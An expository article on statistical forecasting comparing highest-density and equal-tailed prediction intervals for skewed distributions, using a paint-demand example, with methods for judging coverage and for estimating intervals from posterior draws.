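# Highest-density and equal-tailed intervals for skewed forecasts, and how their coverage is judged

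## Predictive distributions, intervals and nominal levels

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for every range of values that a future quantity might take, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a single value. Forecasters of weather, energy demand, epidemics and sales often summarize it as an interval with a stated probability, such as a 95% probability that next week's sales will lie between 12 and 279 litres. Many intervals have the same probability. The two in common use are the equal-tailed interval and the highest-density interval, which can differ a good deal when the forecast has a long tail on one side. A forecaster then has to choose between them, and also needs a way to check the chosen intervals against what happened and to compare models that produce them.

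### A forecast that cannot fall below zero

Suppose a merchant forecasts next week's demand for a slow-selling paint. Most weeks bring a few small orders, and now and then a decorator buys a great deal. The merchant's model gives the demand x, in litres, the density

f(x) = (x / 2500) · e^(−x/50), for x ≥ 0.

A model's predictive distribution is the probability distribution it assigns to an outcome not yet seen. Its density is a curve whose area over any range equals the probability of an outcome in that range. The density here rises from zero to a peak at 50 litres and then falls slowly to the right. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes point forecasts, quantiles and intervals as summaries of the predictive distribution.

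If the merchant wants one number, the forecast offers at least three. The mode, where the density peaks, is 50 litres. The median, which demand has an even chance of exceeding, is 84 litres. The mean is 100 litres because the rare large weeks pull it up. The p-quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability p, so the median is the 0.5-quantile.

None of the three is enough to decide how much paint to keep in stock. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, argues against point forecasts with a very similar example, in which a sales manager may ask for a single target figure but still has to weigh the cost of surplus stock against the profit lost when stock runs out. A merchant who stocks the mean, 100 litres, will run short in about 41% of weeks. Stocking the 0.95-quantile, 237 litres, reduces that to 5%, but this quantile can't be calculated from a point forecast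 alone.

The mode, median and mean differ here because the distribution is skewed, meaning lopsided. The usual measure of skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for any symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long right tail. For the paint it is 1.41.

The standard 95% interval is the point forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast error. For the paint, whose standard deviation is 71 litres, this gives an interval from −39 to 239 litres, even though demand cannot be negative. The interval contains 95.1% of the predictive distribution, which is close to the intended 95%, but the remaining 4.9% lies entirely above the upper end. Demand would therefore exceed 239 litres about one week in twenty, whereas a reader who assumed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution would expect one week in forty.

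Chatfield advises forecasters to check that errors are roughly normal before they use the recipe, and gives reasons to expect that they often are not. Annual economic series that cannot go below zero and that grow steadily tend to leave errors skewed to the right. He also cites a 1971 study by Williams and Goodman of the monthly number of business telephone lines in service, where the forecast errors looked more like a gamma distribution (the family used in the paint example) than a normal one. Forecasts of counts can be even more skewed. *Coherent forecasting of NoGeAR(1) model* (2024), which studies a model for count series, shows marked skewness in the one-step and two-step forecasts for every parameter combination it plots, and rejects symmetric intervals for that reason.

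### Parameters and outcomes

A Bayesian model contains parameters, which are unknown constants such as the long-run average demand for the paint. The modeller starts with a prior distribution for the parameters and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution, which describes what the modeller knows about them. A forecast must also account for the variation in demand from week to week, which would remain even if the merchant knew the long-run average exactly.

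To get a forecast, the modeller averages over the posterior. Stan's *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter in the manual of that widely used Bayesian software, gives the formula for the posterior predictive distribution of a new outcome ỹ, given past data y and parameters θ:

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) · p(θ | y) dθ.

The first factor under the integral is the spread of outcomes for a known θ, and the second is the posterior.

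A normal example in *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) shows how much the posterior distribution of a parameter can differ from the posterior predictive distribution. Observations vary around an unknown mean θ with variance 1. If the posterior for θ is normal with variance τ², the posterior predictive distribution for the next observation is normal with the same centre and variance τ² + 1. With a prior variance of 1 and 99 observations, τ² is 0.01. The 95% interval for θ then extends 0.20 either side of the centre, while the 95% interval for the next observation extends 1.97. A forecaster who issued the narrower interval by mistake would capture only about 15% of new observations. More data would lower this coverage further, because τ² shrinks towards zero while the predictive variance never drops below 1.

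For most models, the predictive distribution has no closed-form formula, so software simulates it. The software draws many parameter values from the posterior and, for each one, draws a random outcome from the model with the parameters set to that value. In an example for counts, Stan draws a rate from the posterior, then draws one count from a Poisson distribution with that rate, and repeats both steps until it has thousands of counts. The spread of the rates accounts for estimation uncertainty, and the random counts add the variation that would remain if the rate were known. From here on, "posterior draws" means these simulated future outcomes, unless the text refers to draws of a parameter.

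Only the predictive distribution can be compared with outcomes, because the merchant will learn how much paint customers bought next week but will never observe the true long-run average. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) bases its account of model checking on this comparison. The analyst simulates data from the fitted model, compares them with the actual data, and treats a clear mismatch as evidence against the model. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) illustrates the simulation step with a three-parameter model of global temperature, running posterior draws of the parameters through the model to produce temperatures that a reader can compare with the record.

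Three kinds of interval are easy to confuse at this point:

- A credible interval contains a parameter with a stated posterior probability, given the data and the prior.
- A confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples, would capture a fixed parameter at a stated rate.
- A prediction interval is meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability.

Writers often use these terms more loosely than this list suggests. Some also call an interval from a posterior predictive distribution a "credible interval", and Chatfield notes that some textbooks call prediction intervals confidence intervals. Checking whether an interval concerns a parameter or an outcome is safer than relying on its name.

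### Many intervals at one nominal level

The nominal level of an interval, written 1 − α, is the forecaster's stated probability that the interval will contain the outcome. The stated probability of a miss is α, so a 95% interval has α = 0.05.

The level alone does not fix the interval. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, describe the freedom that remains. Pick any β between 0 and α, put the lower end at the β-quantile and the upper end at the quantile β + 1 − α, and for a continuous distribution the interval holds probability 1 − α exactly. Since β can take any value in that range, infinitely many intervals qualify. Here are five for the paint, all at 95%:

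| Probability below the interval (β) | Lower end (litres) | Upper end (litres) | Length (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 237.2 | 237.2 |
| 0.09% (highest-density) | 2.1 | 238.3 | 236.1 |
| 1% | 7.4 | 250.6 | 243.2 |
| 2.5% (equal-tailed) | 12.1 | 278.6 | 266.5 |
| 4% | 15.7 | 331.9 | 316.2 |

The equal-tailed interval sets β = α/2, so it runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile and leaves the same probability on each side. Many papers call it the central prediction interval, though it is central only in probability. For the paint, its midpoint is 145 litres, far above the median.

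For a distribution with one peak, the highest-density interval is the shortest interval that holds probability 1 − α. Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, pictures it by slowly lowering a horizontal line from above the density curve. The line first touches the paint's curve at its peak, at 50 litres, then crosses the curve at two points that move apart as the line descends. When the area under the curve between the crossings reaches 95%, the crossings are the ends of the interval, at 2.1 and 238.3 litres. Because the line is level, the density at every value inside the interval is at least as high as at any value outside. On a symmetric curve with one peak, this procedure gives the equal-tailed interval. On the paint's curve, the highest-density interval is 30 litres, or 11%, shorter than the equal-tailed interval.

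When the curve has more than one peak, the line can cut it into separate pieces. Suppose a builder will decide tomorrow whether to place a bulk order, so that demand will be close to either 80 litres or 500. The smallest set that holds 95% of the probability may then be two separate intervals, one around each figure. The smallest set at a given level is called the highest-density region. An equal-tailed interval is always in one piece, so here it would include 300 litres, which almost never occurs. Sosa and colleagues point out this contrast for parameters. Chatfield points it out for forecasts, and prefers the term "forecast region" to "prediction interval" when the set has separate pieces.

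When outcomes are counts, usually no set of values has a probability of exactly 95%. *Predictive Likelihood for Coherent Forecasting of Count Time Series* (2018) follows Rob Hyndman's 1996 definition, in which the region contains every value at least as probable as a threshold, and the threshold is the highest that gives the region a total probability of 1 − α or more. The region can therefore hold somewhat more probability than its nominal level, as can an equal-tailed interval, whose ends must also be whole numbers.

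### Coverage over many forecasts

A sound 95% interval misses the outcome one time in twenty, so a single miss is not evidence of a bad forecast. Once a forecaster has issued many intervals, the stated probability can be tested against the empirical coverage, which is the share of past outcomes that fell inside their forecast intervals. If the merchant has issued 200 weekly intervals at 95%, about 190 should have contained that week's demand. Formal tests assess how far the count can differ from 190 by chance. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) computes coverage the same way, as the percentage of observations between the lower and upper α/2 quantiles, and also reports the average width of the intervals.

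Empirical coverage can differ greatly from the nominal level. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) reports a comparison in which the 95% intervals from DeepNPTS, a neural-network forecaster, contained the outcome only about 66% of the time on average. The intervals therefore missed about one outcome in three, rather than the one in twenty implied by the nominal level.

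Intervals with correct average coverage can still have the wrong coverage in a particular situation, such as a season, a forecast horizon or a group of products. Coverage within such a situation is called conditional coverage. For example, the merchant's intervals might contain demand in 99% of winter weeks and 91% of summer weeks, and still average 95% over a year split evenly between the two.

A lower miss is an outcome below the interval's lower end, and an upper miss is one above its upper end. If the paint model is right, the two intervals each miss about 10 weeks in 200. The equal-tailed interval has roughly five lower and five upper misses, while nearly all of the highest-density interval's misses are upper ones. Coverage alone doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a merchant who fears running out of stock.

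When each interval in a set has 95% coverage, the probability that all of them contain their outcomes is generally lower than 95%. Chatfield warns that a forecaster who issues a separate 95% interval for each month of the coming year has a much greater than 5% chance of at least one miss. If the twelve outcomes were independent, that chance would be 46%. A forecaster who wants a 95% probability that the whole year falls inside the band has to build wider intervals.

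## Why skewness separates the two intervals

The paint forecast's density is 0.0038 per litre at the bottom of its equal-tailed interval (12.1 litres) and 0.00042 per litre at the top (278.6 litres), about a ninth as high. A strip holding 0.1% of the probability is therefore about nine times as wide at the top as at the bottom.

The merchant can therefore shorten the interval while keeping 95% of the probability inside it. Lowering the upper end by 2.3 litres removes 0.1%, and lowering the lower end by only 0.3 litres adds it back, so the interval becomes 2 litres shorter. Each further 0.1% moved this way shortens it a little less, because the density at the upper end rises and the density at the lower end falls as both ends move down. The highest-density interval runs from 2.1 to 238.3 litres, where the density at both ends is 0.00081 per litre and no further shift shortens the interval.

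### The equal-density condition

The same argument works for any continuous forecast. With β again the probability below the interval, write the ends as l = Q(β) and u = Q(β + 1 − α), where Q(p) is the p-quantile. The length is

W(β) = Q(β + 1 − α) − Q(β).

A quantile moves fast where the density f is low and slowly where it is high: its slope is 1/f. The length therefore changes with β at the rate

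W′(β) = 1/f(u) − 1/f(l),

which is zero exactly when f(l) = f(u). Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, reach this condition by minimizing u − l subject to the constraint that the interval holds probability 1 − α.

Equal densities could in principle mark a maximum of the length instead of a minimum. The second derivative settles which:

W″(β) = f′(l)/f(l)³ − f′(u)/f(u)³.

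If the curve has one peak and the interval contains it, the curve is rising at l and falling at u, so W″ is positive and the interval is the shortest. An interval entirely on one side of the peak can't have equal densities at its ends unless the curve has a flat stretch.

Sometimes no value of β satisfies the condition. Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, point out that the minimum must then be at β = 0 or β = α. The interval starts at the lowest possible outcome when β = 0 and ends at the highest when β = α.

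O'Neill (2022), in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions*, proves that no closed set, whether or not it is an interval, can hold the same probability as the highest-density region in less total length. The highest-density region is the set H where the density is at least some height h. Let A be any other set with the same probability, and remove the part that H and A share. The remainders hold equal probability, but the density is at least h throughout H's remainder and below h throughout A's, so A's remainder must be at least as long.

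The highest-density interval also holds at least as much probability as any other interval of the same length, as *Finding the shortest interval with given mass* (2009) explains. A merchant who could plan only for a range about 236 litres wide would capture the most probability with the range from 2.1 to 238.3 litres.

### Where the two intervals coincide

Suppose the density is symmetric about a centre m and falls away on both sides. The endpoints of the highest-density interval have equal density, so they lie at m − d and m + d for some distance d. By symmetry, the probability below m − d equals the probability above m + d, so each is α/2 and the interval is also the equal-tailed one.

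Symmetry alone doesn't make the two intervals the same. Brehmer and Gneiting note that for an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, every interval of length 1 − α in that range is a shortest interval, and the equal-tailed interval is just one of them. The Beta(½, ½) distribution has a symmetric, U-shaped density between 0 and 1, and its 80% equal-tailed interval runs from 0.024 to 0.976, a length of 0.95. The density is equal at the two ends, but W″ is negative there, which makes this the longest 80% interval. The 80% interval from 0 to 0.905 is shorter, and the 80% highest-density region, which consists of one piece at each edge, has a total length of 0.69.

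Askanazi and colleagues observe that as the nominal level falls towards zero, the equal-tailed interval shrinks towards the median and the shortest interval shrinks towards the mode. On a skewed curve with one peak, these are different points. In the paint example, the median is 84 litres and the mode is 50 litres.

The two intervals also grow differently as the level rises. The equal-tailed interval always takes half of any added probability from each side. De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026) show in *Mean-Tilted Intervals* that each end of the shortest interval adds a share proportional to the steepness of the density at the opposite end. At 95%, the paint's density is about 29 times as steep at the lower end as at the upper end, so if the merchant raises the level slightly, about 97% of the added probability comes from the upper end.

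### The exponential distribution

The exponential distribution with mean 1, a common model for waiting times, has density f(x) = e^(−x) for x ≥ 0. The density decreases from its peak at zero, so f(l) is greater than f(u) for every interval from l to u. Shifting an interval down while keeping its probability fixed therefore shortens it, until the lower end reaches zero.

For an exponential forecast with mean 1, the probability above x is e^(−x), so the point with probability p above it is −ln p. At 95%, the equal-tailed interval runs from −ln 0.975 to −ln 0.025, or 0.025 to 3.689, a length of 3.66. The highest-density interval runs from 0 to −ln 0.05, or 2.996, and is about 18% shorter.

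The two intervals differ in two strips that each hold 2.5% of the probability. The equal-tailed interval leaves out the strip from 0 to 0.025, where the density is highest, and includes the strip from 2.996 to 3.689, which is 27 times as wide. Liu and colleagues plot a similar case, in which the posterior density of a variance parameter peaks at the boundary and the equal-tailed interval leaves out a narrow range of the most probable values.

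The saving depends on the nominal level. The equal-tailed interval is ln((2 − α)/α) long and the highest-density interval ln(1/α), so the difference is ln(2 − α), which never exceeds 0.69. Both intervals keep growing as the level rises, and the relative saving shrinks:

| Nominal level | Equal-tailed length | Highest-density length | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.69 | 37% |
| 80% | 2.20 | 1.61 | 27% |
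| 95% | 3.66 | 3.00 | 18% |
| 99% | 5.29 | 4.61 | 13% |

The shortest interval can be much narrower than the equal-tailed one even when the distribution has no long tail. Askanazi and colleagues use the Beta(1, 10) distribution, whose density also falls from the start of its range, but whose range ends at 1. At 75%, its shortest interval runs from 0 to 0.13 and its equal-tailed interval runs from 0.013 to 0.188, so the shortest is 26% narrower.

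### The lognormal distribution

An outcome is lognormal if its logarithm is normal. One example is X = e^Z, where Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of X at x = e^z is φ(z) · e^(−z), where φ is the standard normal density. The factor e^(−z) appears because taking exponentials stretches the upper half of the normal curve, lowering the density there, and compresses the lower half, raising it.

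This curve starts at zero, rises to a peak at 0.37 and then falls, so both ends of the highest-density interval satisfy the equal-density condition. Write the ends as e^(z₁) and e^(z₂). Taking logarithms of the two densities gives

z₁²/2 + z₁ = z₂²/2 + z₂.

Moving everything to one side and dividing by z₂ − z₁ leaves z₁ + z₂ = −2, or

z₁ = −2 − z₂.

The interval must also hold 95%, so the normal probability between −2 − z₂ and z₂ has to be 0.95. Solving this numerically gives z₂ = 1.646 and z₁ = −3.646. The highest-density interval for X therefore runs from about 0.026 to 5.19. The equal-tailed interval uses z = ±1.96 and runs from 0.141 to 7.10, so the highest-density interval is about 26% shorter. It leaves 0.013% of the probability below it and 4.99% above. (On the log scale, where the forecast is symmetric, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 is itself the shortest.)

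Multiplying Z by σ before exponentiating changes the condition to z₁ + z₂ = −2σ. With σ = 0.5, the reduction in length at 95% drops to 10%. As σ approaches zero, the lognormal becomes nearly normal and the two intervals converge.

### A skewness approximation

De Leon and colleagues measure an interval's position by its retained mean, the average of the outcomes inside it. The paint's overall mean is 100 litres, but the retained mean is 96 litres for the 95% equal-tailed interval and 90 litres for the highest-density interval. Both are below 100 because both intervals exclude some of the rare large weeks, and the highest-density interval excludes more of them.

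For mild skewness, they approximate these shifts with a single formula. Let γ be the skewness, let q be the standard normal quantile at 1 − α/2 (1.96 for a 95% interval), and let

K = q · φ(q) / (1 − α).

The retained mean then differs from the overall mean by about −γK standard deviations of the outcome for the shortest interval, and by about −γK/3 for the equal-tailed interval. K is 0.281 at 80% and 0.121 at 95%. For the paint at 95%, the formula gives a retained mean of 88 litres for the shortest interval and 96 litres for the equal-tailed interval.

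The factor of three follows from the Cornish–Fisher expansion behind the formula, which writes a mildly skewed outcome, in standard deviations from its mean, as z + γ(z² − 1)/6, where z is standard normal. The equal-tailed interval cuts at z = ±q. With positive skewness, the outcomes it cuts off at the top lie further from the mean than those it cuts off at the bottom, which lowers the retained mean by γK/3. For the shortest interval, the equal-density condition gives z₁ + z₂ = −2γ/3, so the interval shifts towards the short tail by γ/3 on the z scale. This shift lowers the retained mean by a further 2γK/3, for a total of γK, three times the equal-tailed figure. The equal-density condition agrees with the one for the lognormal, whose skewness is close to 3σ when σ is small.

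De Leon and colleagues compare the approximation with exact shifts at 80%, in standard deviations:

| Distribution | Skewness | Equal-tailed, exact | Equal-tailed, approximate | Shortest, exact | Shortest, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(16, 0.25) | 0.50 | −0.047 | −0.047 | −0.140 | −0.141 |
| Beta(2, 5) | 0.60 | −0.069 | −0.056 | −0.277 | −0.168 |
| Gamma(4, 1) | 1.00 | −0.092 | −0.094 | −0.273 | −0.281 |
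| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 1.75 | −0.128 | −0.164 | −0.323 | −0.492 |
| Exponential | 2.00 | −0.169 | −0.187 | −0.402 | −0.562 |

The approximation works well for the two gamma distributions, which are close to normal. For the exponential, it overstates the shortest interval's shift by 40%, partly because the formula ignores the boundary at zero, where the interval's lower end has to stop. De Leon and colleagues offer these values as starting points for a search rather than as a way to compute the shortest interval, which seems right given the errors in the lower rows.

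The slope and curvature of W at β = α/2 give a similar rule for length. When the skewness γ is mild, the highest-density interval is shorter than the equal-tailed one by a fraction of about γ²/18. For 95% intervals, the rule gives a reduction of 11.1% for the paint, where the exact figure is 11.4%, and 22% for the exponential, where the exact figure is 18%. For the lognormal with σ = 1, whose skewness is 6.2, it gives an impossible reduction of more than 200%.

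### Why skewness alone does not fix the gap

Two forecasts can have the same skewness but quite different gaps between their intervals. A lognormal with σ = 0.551 and the exponential both have a skewness of 2. At 95%, the highest-density interval is 12% shorter than the equal-tailed interval for the lognormal and 18% shorter for the exponential. A more skewed forecast can even have a smaller gap. The lognormal with σ = 0.5 is more skewed than the paint forecast (1.75 against 1.41), but its percentage reduction in length is slightly smaller. In the table, Beta(2, 5) and Gamma(4, 1) have almost identical shifts for the shortest interval, −0.277 and −0.273, although the gamma is much more skewed.

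Skewness can change greatly while the intervals barely move, because it averages cubed deviations and very rare outcomes can dominate it. Suppose the merchant learns that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge order next week, between 9,900 and 10,100 litres. Adding this to the forecast raises its skewness from 1.41 to about 54. Yet each endpoint of both 95% intervals moves by less than a quarter of a litre, because the added probability is tiny and lies far outside both intervals.

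The gap between the two intervals depends much more on the density curve near their ends than on overall skewness. If the densities at the two ends of the equal-tailed interval differ greatly and change slowly as the ends move, the interval must slide a long way, with its probability held fixed, before they become equal and the interval is as short as possible. For Beta(2, 5), the densities at the ends of the 80% equal-tailed interval differ by a factor of about two, and the curve there is less steep, relative to its standard deviation, than a normal curve would be. Its shortest interval is therefore much further from the equal-tailed one than its modest skewness suggests.

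## Computing both intervals from posterior draws

The ends of the paint intervals came from a formula for the density. Most models supply only posterior draws, often 1,000 to 4,000, so software has to estimate both intervals from those. The estimated ends vary between simulation runs, even when the model and data stay the same. This variation, called Monte Carlo error, affects the two intervals differently.

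### Reading off two quantiles

To compute the equal-tailed interval, the software sorts the draws and takes two of them as endpoints. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) gives the usual rule. With T draws in sorted order, the lower endpoint is draw number (α/2)T and the upper endpoint is draw number (1 − α/2)T, with both numbers rounded up. For a 95% interval (α = 0.05) from 1,000 draws, the endpoints are the 25th and 975th draws.

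The standard error of an estimated p-quantile from n independent draws is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n) / f(Q(p)).

The numerator is the typical error in the share of draws below Q(p). Dividing by the density converts that error into litres. For the paint, 1,000 draws give a standard error of 1.3 litres at the lower end and 12 litres at the upper end, where the density is a ninth as high. With 10,000 draws, the standard errors fall to 0.4 and 3.7 litres.

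An interval's content is the share of the predictive distribution inside it. The content of the estimated equal-tailed interval also varies between runs, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the forecast's shape. With 1,000 independent draws from any continuous forecast, the content averages 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

### The sliding window

The standard method for the highest-density interval, which Liu and colleagues credit to Chen and Shao (1999), has four steps:

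1. Sort the n draws.
2. Let k be (1 − α)n, rounded up. This is the number of draws the interval must hold.
3. For every possible starting draw j, from 1 to n − k + 1, compute the distance from draw j to draw j + k − 1.
4. Keep the window with the shortest distance.

Suppose ten draws of paint demand, in order, are 14, 27, 41, 55, 70, 88, 106, 131, 168 and 240 litres. An 80% window must contain eight consecutive draws. The shortest of the three candidates is 14 to 131 (117 litres long), followed by 27 to 168 (141 litres) and 41 to 240 (199 litres).

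Gelman (2020), in *Shortest posterior intervals*, lists the candidate 95% intervals for 1,000 draws. The first runs from draw 1 to draw 951, the second from draw 2 to draw 952, and so on to the fiftieth, from draw 50 to draw 1,000. Each window holds 951 draws, counting both ends, whereas the steps above give 51 windows of 950. The difference hardly matters with 1,000 draws but can with a few dozen.

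### Why the shortest window is noisy and too short

Each window's measured length is its true length plus a random error. Choosing the shortest window favours those whose draws happen to lie unusually close together, so the selected window tends to be too short and to hold less than the stated probability.

The loss has a limit that is the same for every continuous forecast. The shortest window can't hold less than whichever candidate has the lowest content, and the average content of that candidate depends only on the number of draws and the level. A forecast spread evenly over a range reaches the limit, because there the shortest window is also the one with the lowest content. At 95%, with independent draws, the averages are:

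| Draws | Content of a window whose start is fixed in advance | Content of the shortest window, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| 4,000 | 95.0% | 94.6% |

With a few thousand draws, the shortfall is therefore under half a percentage point, which is small compared with the errors of most forecasting models, but with 100 draws it is serious.

The position of the shortest interval is less certain than the probability it contains. On a normal curve, the true shortest 95% interval starts at the 2.5% quantile, but a 95% interval that starts at the 1.5% or 3.5% quantile is less than 2% longer. Random error can easily hide a difference that small, so the shortest window in the draws may start well away from the true starting point.

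By a rough calculation, errors in the ends of a highest-density interval shrink with the cube root of the number of draws, n. Halving them therefore takes eight times as many draws, compared with four times as many for an equal-tailed interval. Let δ be the distance, in probability, between a window's start and the best start. Near the best start, the window's true length exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to δ². The random error in the difference between the two windows' measured lengths is of order √(δ/n), because the windows share all but about nδ draws at each end. This error is as large as the true difference when δ is of order n^(−1/3), which gives the cube-root rate.

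Skewed forecasts can avoid much of this problem. A window that starts at the paint's 25th draw is about 30 litres longer, on average, than one that starts at the first, and sampling noise is rarely large enough to reverse that difference. The shortest window usually starts within the first ten or so draws, so its upper end is near the 950th draw. That draw has a standard error of about 8 litres, compared with 12 for the upper end of the equal-tailed interval.

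### Smoothing the ends with Spin

Liu and colleagues designed an estimator called Spin, for "shortest probability interval", to reduce the noise and the shortfall. It starts from the shortest window and replaces each endpoint with a weighted average of about √n nearby draws (about 22 when n is 500). The weights are greatest at the original endpoint and decrease linearly on either side.

Spin chooses the weights that minimize the estimated mean squared error of the end, which is its variance plus the square of its bias. Standard formulas give the approximate mean, variance and covariance of sorted draws in terms of the quantiles and the density, both of which Spin estimates from the draws. The estimated error is then a quadratic function of the weights, and the weights must satisfy linear constraints, such as summing to 1, so quadratic programming can find them.

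Weights calculated this way removed much of the bias but left the variance about as large as before, because they came from the same noisy draws. Liu and colleagues therefore added a bootstrap, in which they resampled the original draws with replacement 50 times, calculated the weights for each resample, and used the average weights.

They tested 95% intervals on three distributions: the normal, the t with 5 degrees of freedom (symmetric, with heavier tails) and the gamma with shape 3 (skewed to the right). For each, they drew samples of 100, 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and repeated this 20,000 times. The plain shortest window was too short and contained the least probability of the methods compared. Spin had a smaller mean squared error at every sample size, and the probability its intervals contained was closer to 95%. For the normal, Spin located the ends of the interval better with 300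 draws than the plain window did with 500.

The equal-tailed interval was still competitive where the two targets coincide. It was more accurate than Spin for the normal distribution and less accurate for the t. The most accurate method was to fit the correct family of distributions and compute the interval from the fitted curve, but fitting a normal curve to draws from the t gave badly wrong intervals.

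These tests cover smooth distributions with one peak, and the formulas behind the weights assume independent draws. Gelman, who developed Spin with two coauthors, wrote in 2020 that the method works well in the paper but that "I don't really trust it in general". He wanted a simpler and more robust method.

Liu and colleagues say that when draws take little computing, it could be simpler to double the sample. By the cube-root rule, doubling cuts the error in the plain window's ends by about a fifth. They recommend Spin for models in which hours or days of computing produce only a few hundred effective draws. Forecasters can often also simulate several outcomes for each parameter draw. This takes little computing but doesn't reduce the error from having too few parameter draws.

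### Correlated draws

Complex models usually rely on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates each parameter draw by modifying the one before. Successive draws are then correlated and carry less information than independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate a quantity equally well. If the correlation between successive draws is ρ and dies away geometrically, the effective sample size for the mean is

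n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

Liu and colleagues simulated such a case, drawing two normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 from a Gibbs sampler, which updates one variable at a time. Successive draws of either variable then have a correlation of 0.81, so the 2,000 draws from their two chains are equivalent to about 210 independent ones. They kept every tenth draw, which left 200, and Spin again located the ends of the interval much better than the plain window did.

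Simulated outcomes are often much closer to independent than the parameter draws used to generate them, because each outcome includes fresh random variation. In the earlier normal example with 99 observations, uncertainty about the mean makes up only about 1% of the predictive variance. If a chain with ρ = 0.81 produced 2,000 draws of that mean, they would be equivalent to about 210 independent draws, but the 2,000 simulated outcomes would be equivalent to about 1,840. The advantage shrinks when parameter uncertainty makes up most of the forecast's spread, as it can in long-range forecasts that depend on an uncertain growth rate.

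The effective sample size also depends on the feature of the distribution being estimated. In ArviZ, a Python package for analysing Bayesian models, the effective sample size function reports a "bulk" figure by default, which describes the centre of the distribution. The tail figure is more relevant to the ends of a 95% interval and can be much lower.

*Highest Density Interval (HDI)*, a help page for the R package bayestestR, repeats John Kruschke's recommendation of an effective sample size of at least 10,000 for precise 95% limits, and notes that most Bayesian packages produce only 4,000 draws by default. For the paint's equal-tailed interval, going from 4,000 effective draws to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the upper end from 5.8 litres to 3.7. Whether that is worth the extra computing depends on the decision, and a merchant who orders paint in 20-litre drums would hardly notice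 the difference.

### Outcomes with a boundary

The sliding window starts and ends at draws, so it excludes a boundary of the forecast's range unless a draw falls exactly on it. For example, the 95% highest-density interval of an exponential forecast starts at zero, but the window starts at the smallest draw or later. Any outcome between zero and the smallest draw would count as a miss, although the density is highest there.

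Gelman's remedy is to add candidate intervals that start or end at the boundary. With 1,000 draws, a lower bound a and an upper bound b, the added intervals run from a to the 950th draw and from the 51st draw to b. Liu and colleagues get the same effect by adding an artificial draw at each known boundary before they search. When they did this for a posterior that peaks at zero, Spin tended to put the lower endpoint at the boundary, as it should.

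### Forecasts with several peaks

The sliding window always returns a single interval. In the example of the builder who may place a bulk order, demand might be equally likely to be near 80 litres or near 500, with a standard deviation of 20 litres around each. The shortest single 95% interval would then run from 47 to 533 litres, a length of 486 litres. The 95% highest-density region would have two pieces, 41 to 119 litres and 461 to 539 litres, with a total length of 157 litres. The R-universe documentation for an R function that computes highest-density intervals warns that its single interval may include low-density values between the peaks, but the function has an option to return separate pieces.

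Hyndman's 1996 method finds the pieces even when their number isn't known in advance. For a 95% region, the software evaluates the predictive density at each draw and uses the 5th percentile of these density values as a threshold. The region is every x where the density is at or above the threshold. It holds about 95% of the distribution because about 95% of the draws have densities that high.

The method needs a density curve. One way to get it is to average the model's density p(x | θ) over the parameter draws. If the model has no formula for this density, the software can smooth the simulated outcomes into a curve. However, smoothing blurs narrow peaks and can spread probability below zero for an outcome that cannot be negative.

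O'Neill calls this the "up-down" approach, because it moves a density threshold up or down until the region has the right probability. The "left-right" approach fixes the probability and moves one end of the interval until the length is smallest, which is how the sliding window works. He finds the up-down approach more general but usually less accurate, because it searches for the threshold crossings on a grid of points. A coarse grid can also miss a remote part of the density. The left-right approach avoids the grid, but the analyst must know beforehand how many pieces the region has.

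For counts, software can skip the density curve. It tallies how often each value occurs among the draws and adds values to the region, most frequent first, until their combined share reaches 95%.

### Retaining more draws to guarantee the content

De Leon and colleagues correct the shortfall by requiring the window to hold more than 1 − α of the draws. They want a tolerance interval, which holds at least a stated share of the distribution in a stated proportion of repeated samples. For example, they might require an interval computed from 1,000 draws to hold at least 95% of the distribution in 95% of simulation runs.

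They calibrate the required number of draws, k, on n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a content of 95%, they slide a window of length 0.95 along these numbers and record the most points it captures. They repeat this many times with new numbers and set k to the smallest count that exceeds this maximum in at least 95% of runs. In those runs, every window holding k points is longer than 0.95. Likewise, for n draws from any continuous forecast, every window holding k draws, including the shortest, has a content above 95% in at least 95% of runs.

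At 95% content and 95% confidence, k is about 968 of 1,000 draws, or 3,835 of 4,000. For the paint, the guarantee raises the typical length of the interval from 236 litres to about 263 with 1,000 draws. That is nearly as long as the ordinary equal-tailed interval, which has no such guarantee. With 4,000 draws, the typical length is about 248 litres.

Small samples can't provide the guarantee at all. Even the full range, from the smallest draw to the largest, holds a content c with 95% confidence only if

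1 − n(1 − c)c^(n−1) − c^n ≥ 0.95.

This requires at least 46 draws for a content of 90%, 93 for 95% and 473 for 99%.

De Leon and colleagues tested the method on eight distributions, six of them asymmetric, with 1,000 samples for each combination of distribution, sample size and content. They compared it with Wilks intervals, which run from the smallest draw to the largest, and with Young–Mathew intervals, which interpolate between sorted draws. For a content of 95%, the share of samples in which the interval held enough varied across the eight distributions as follows:

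| Draws | Scan-calibrated window | Young–Mathew | Wilks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.2–97.3% | 95.5–96.8% | 96.2–97.3% |
| 500 | 96.2–99.1% | 94.2–96.6% | 100% |
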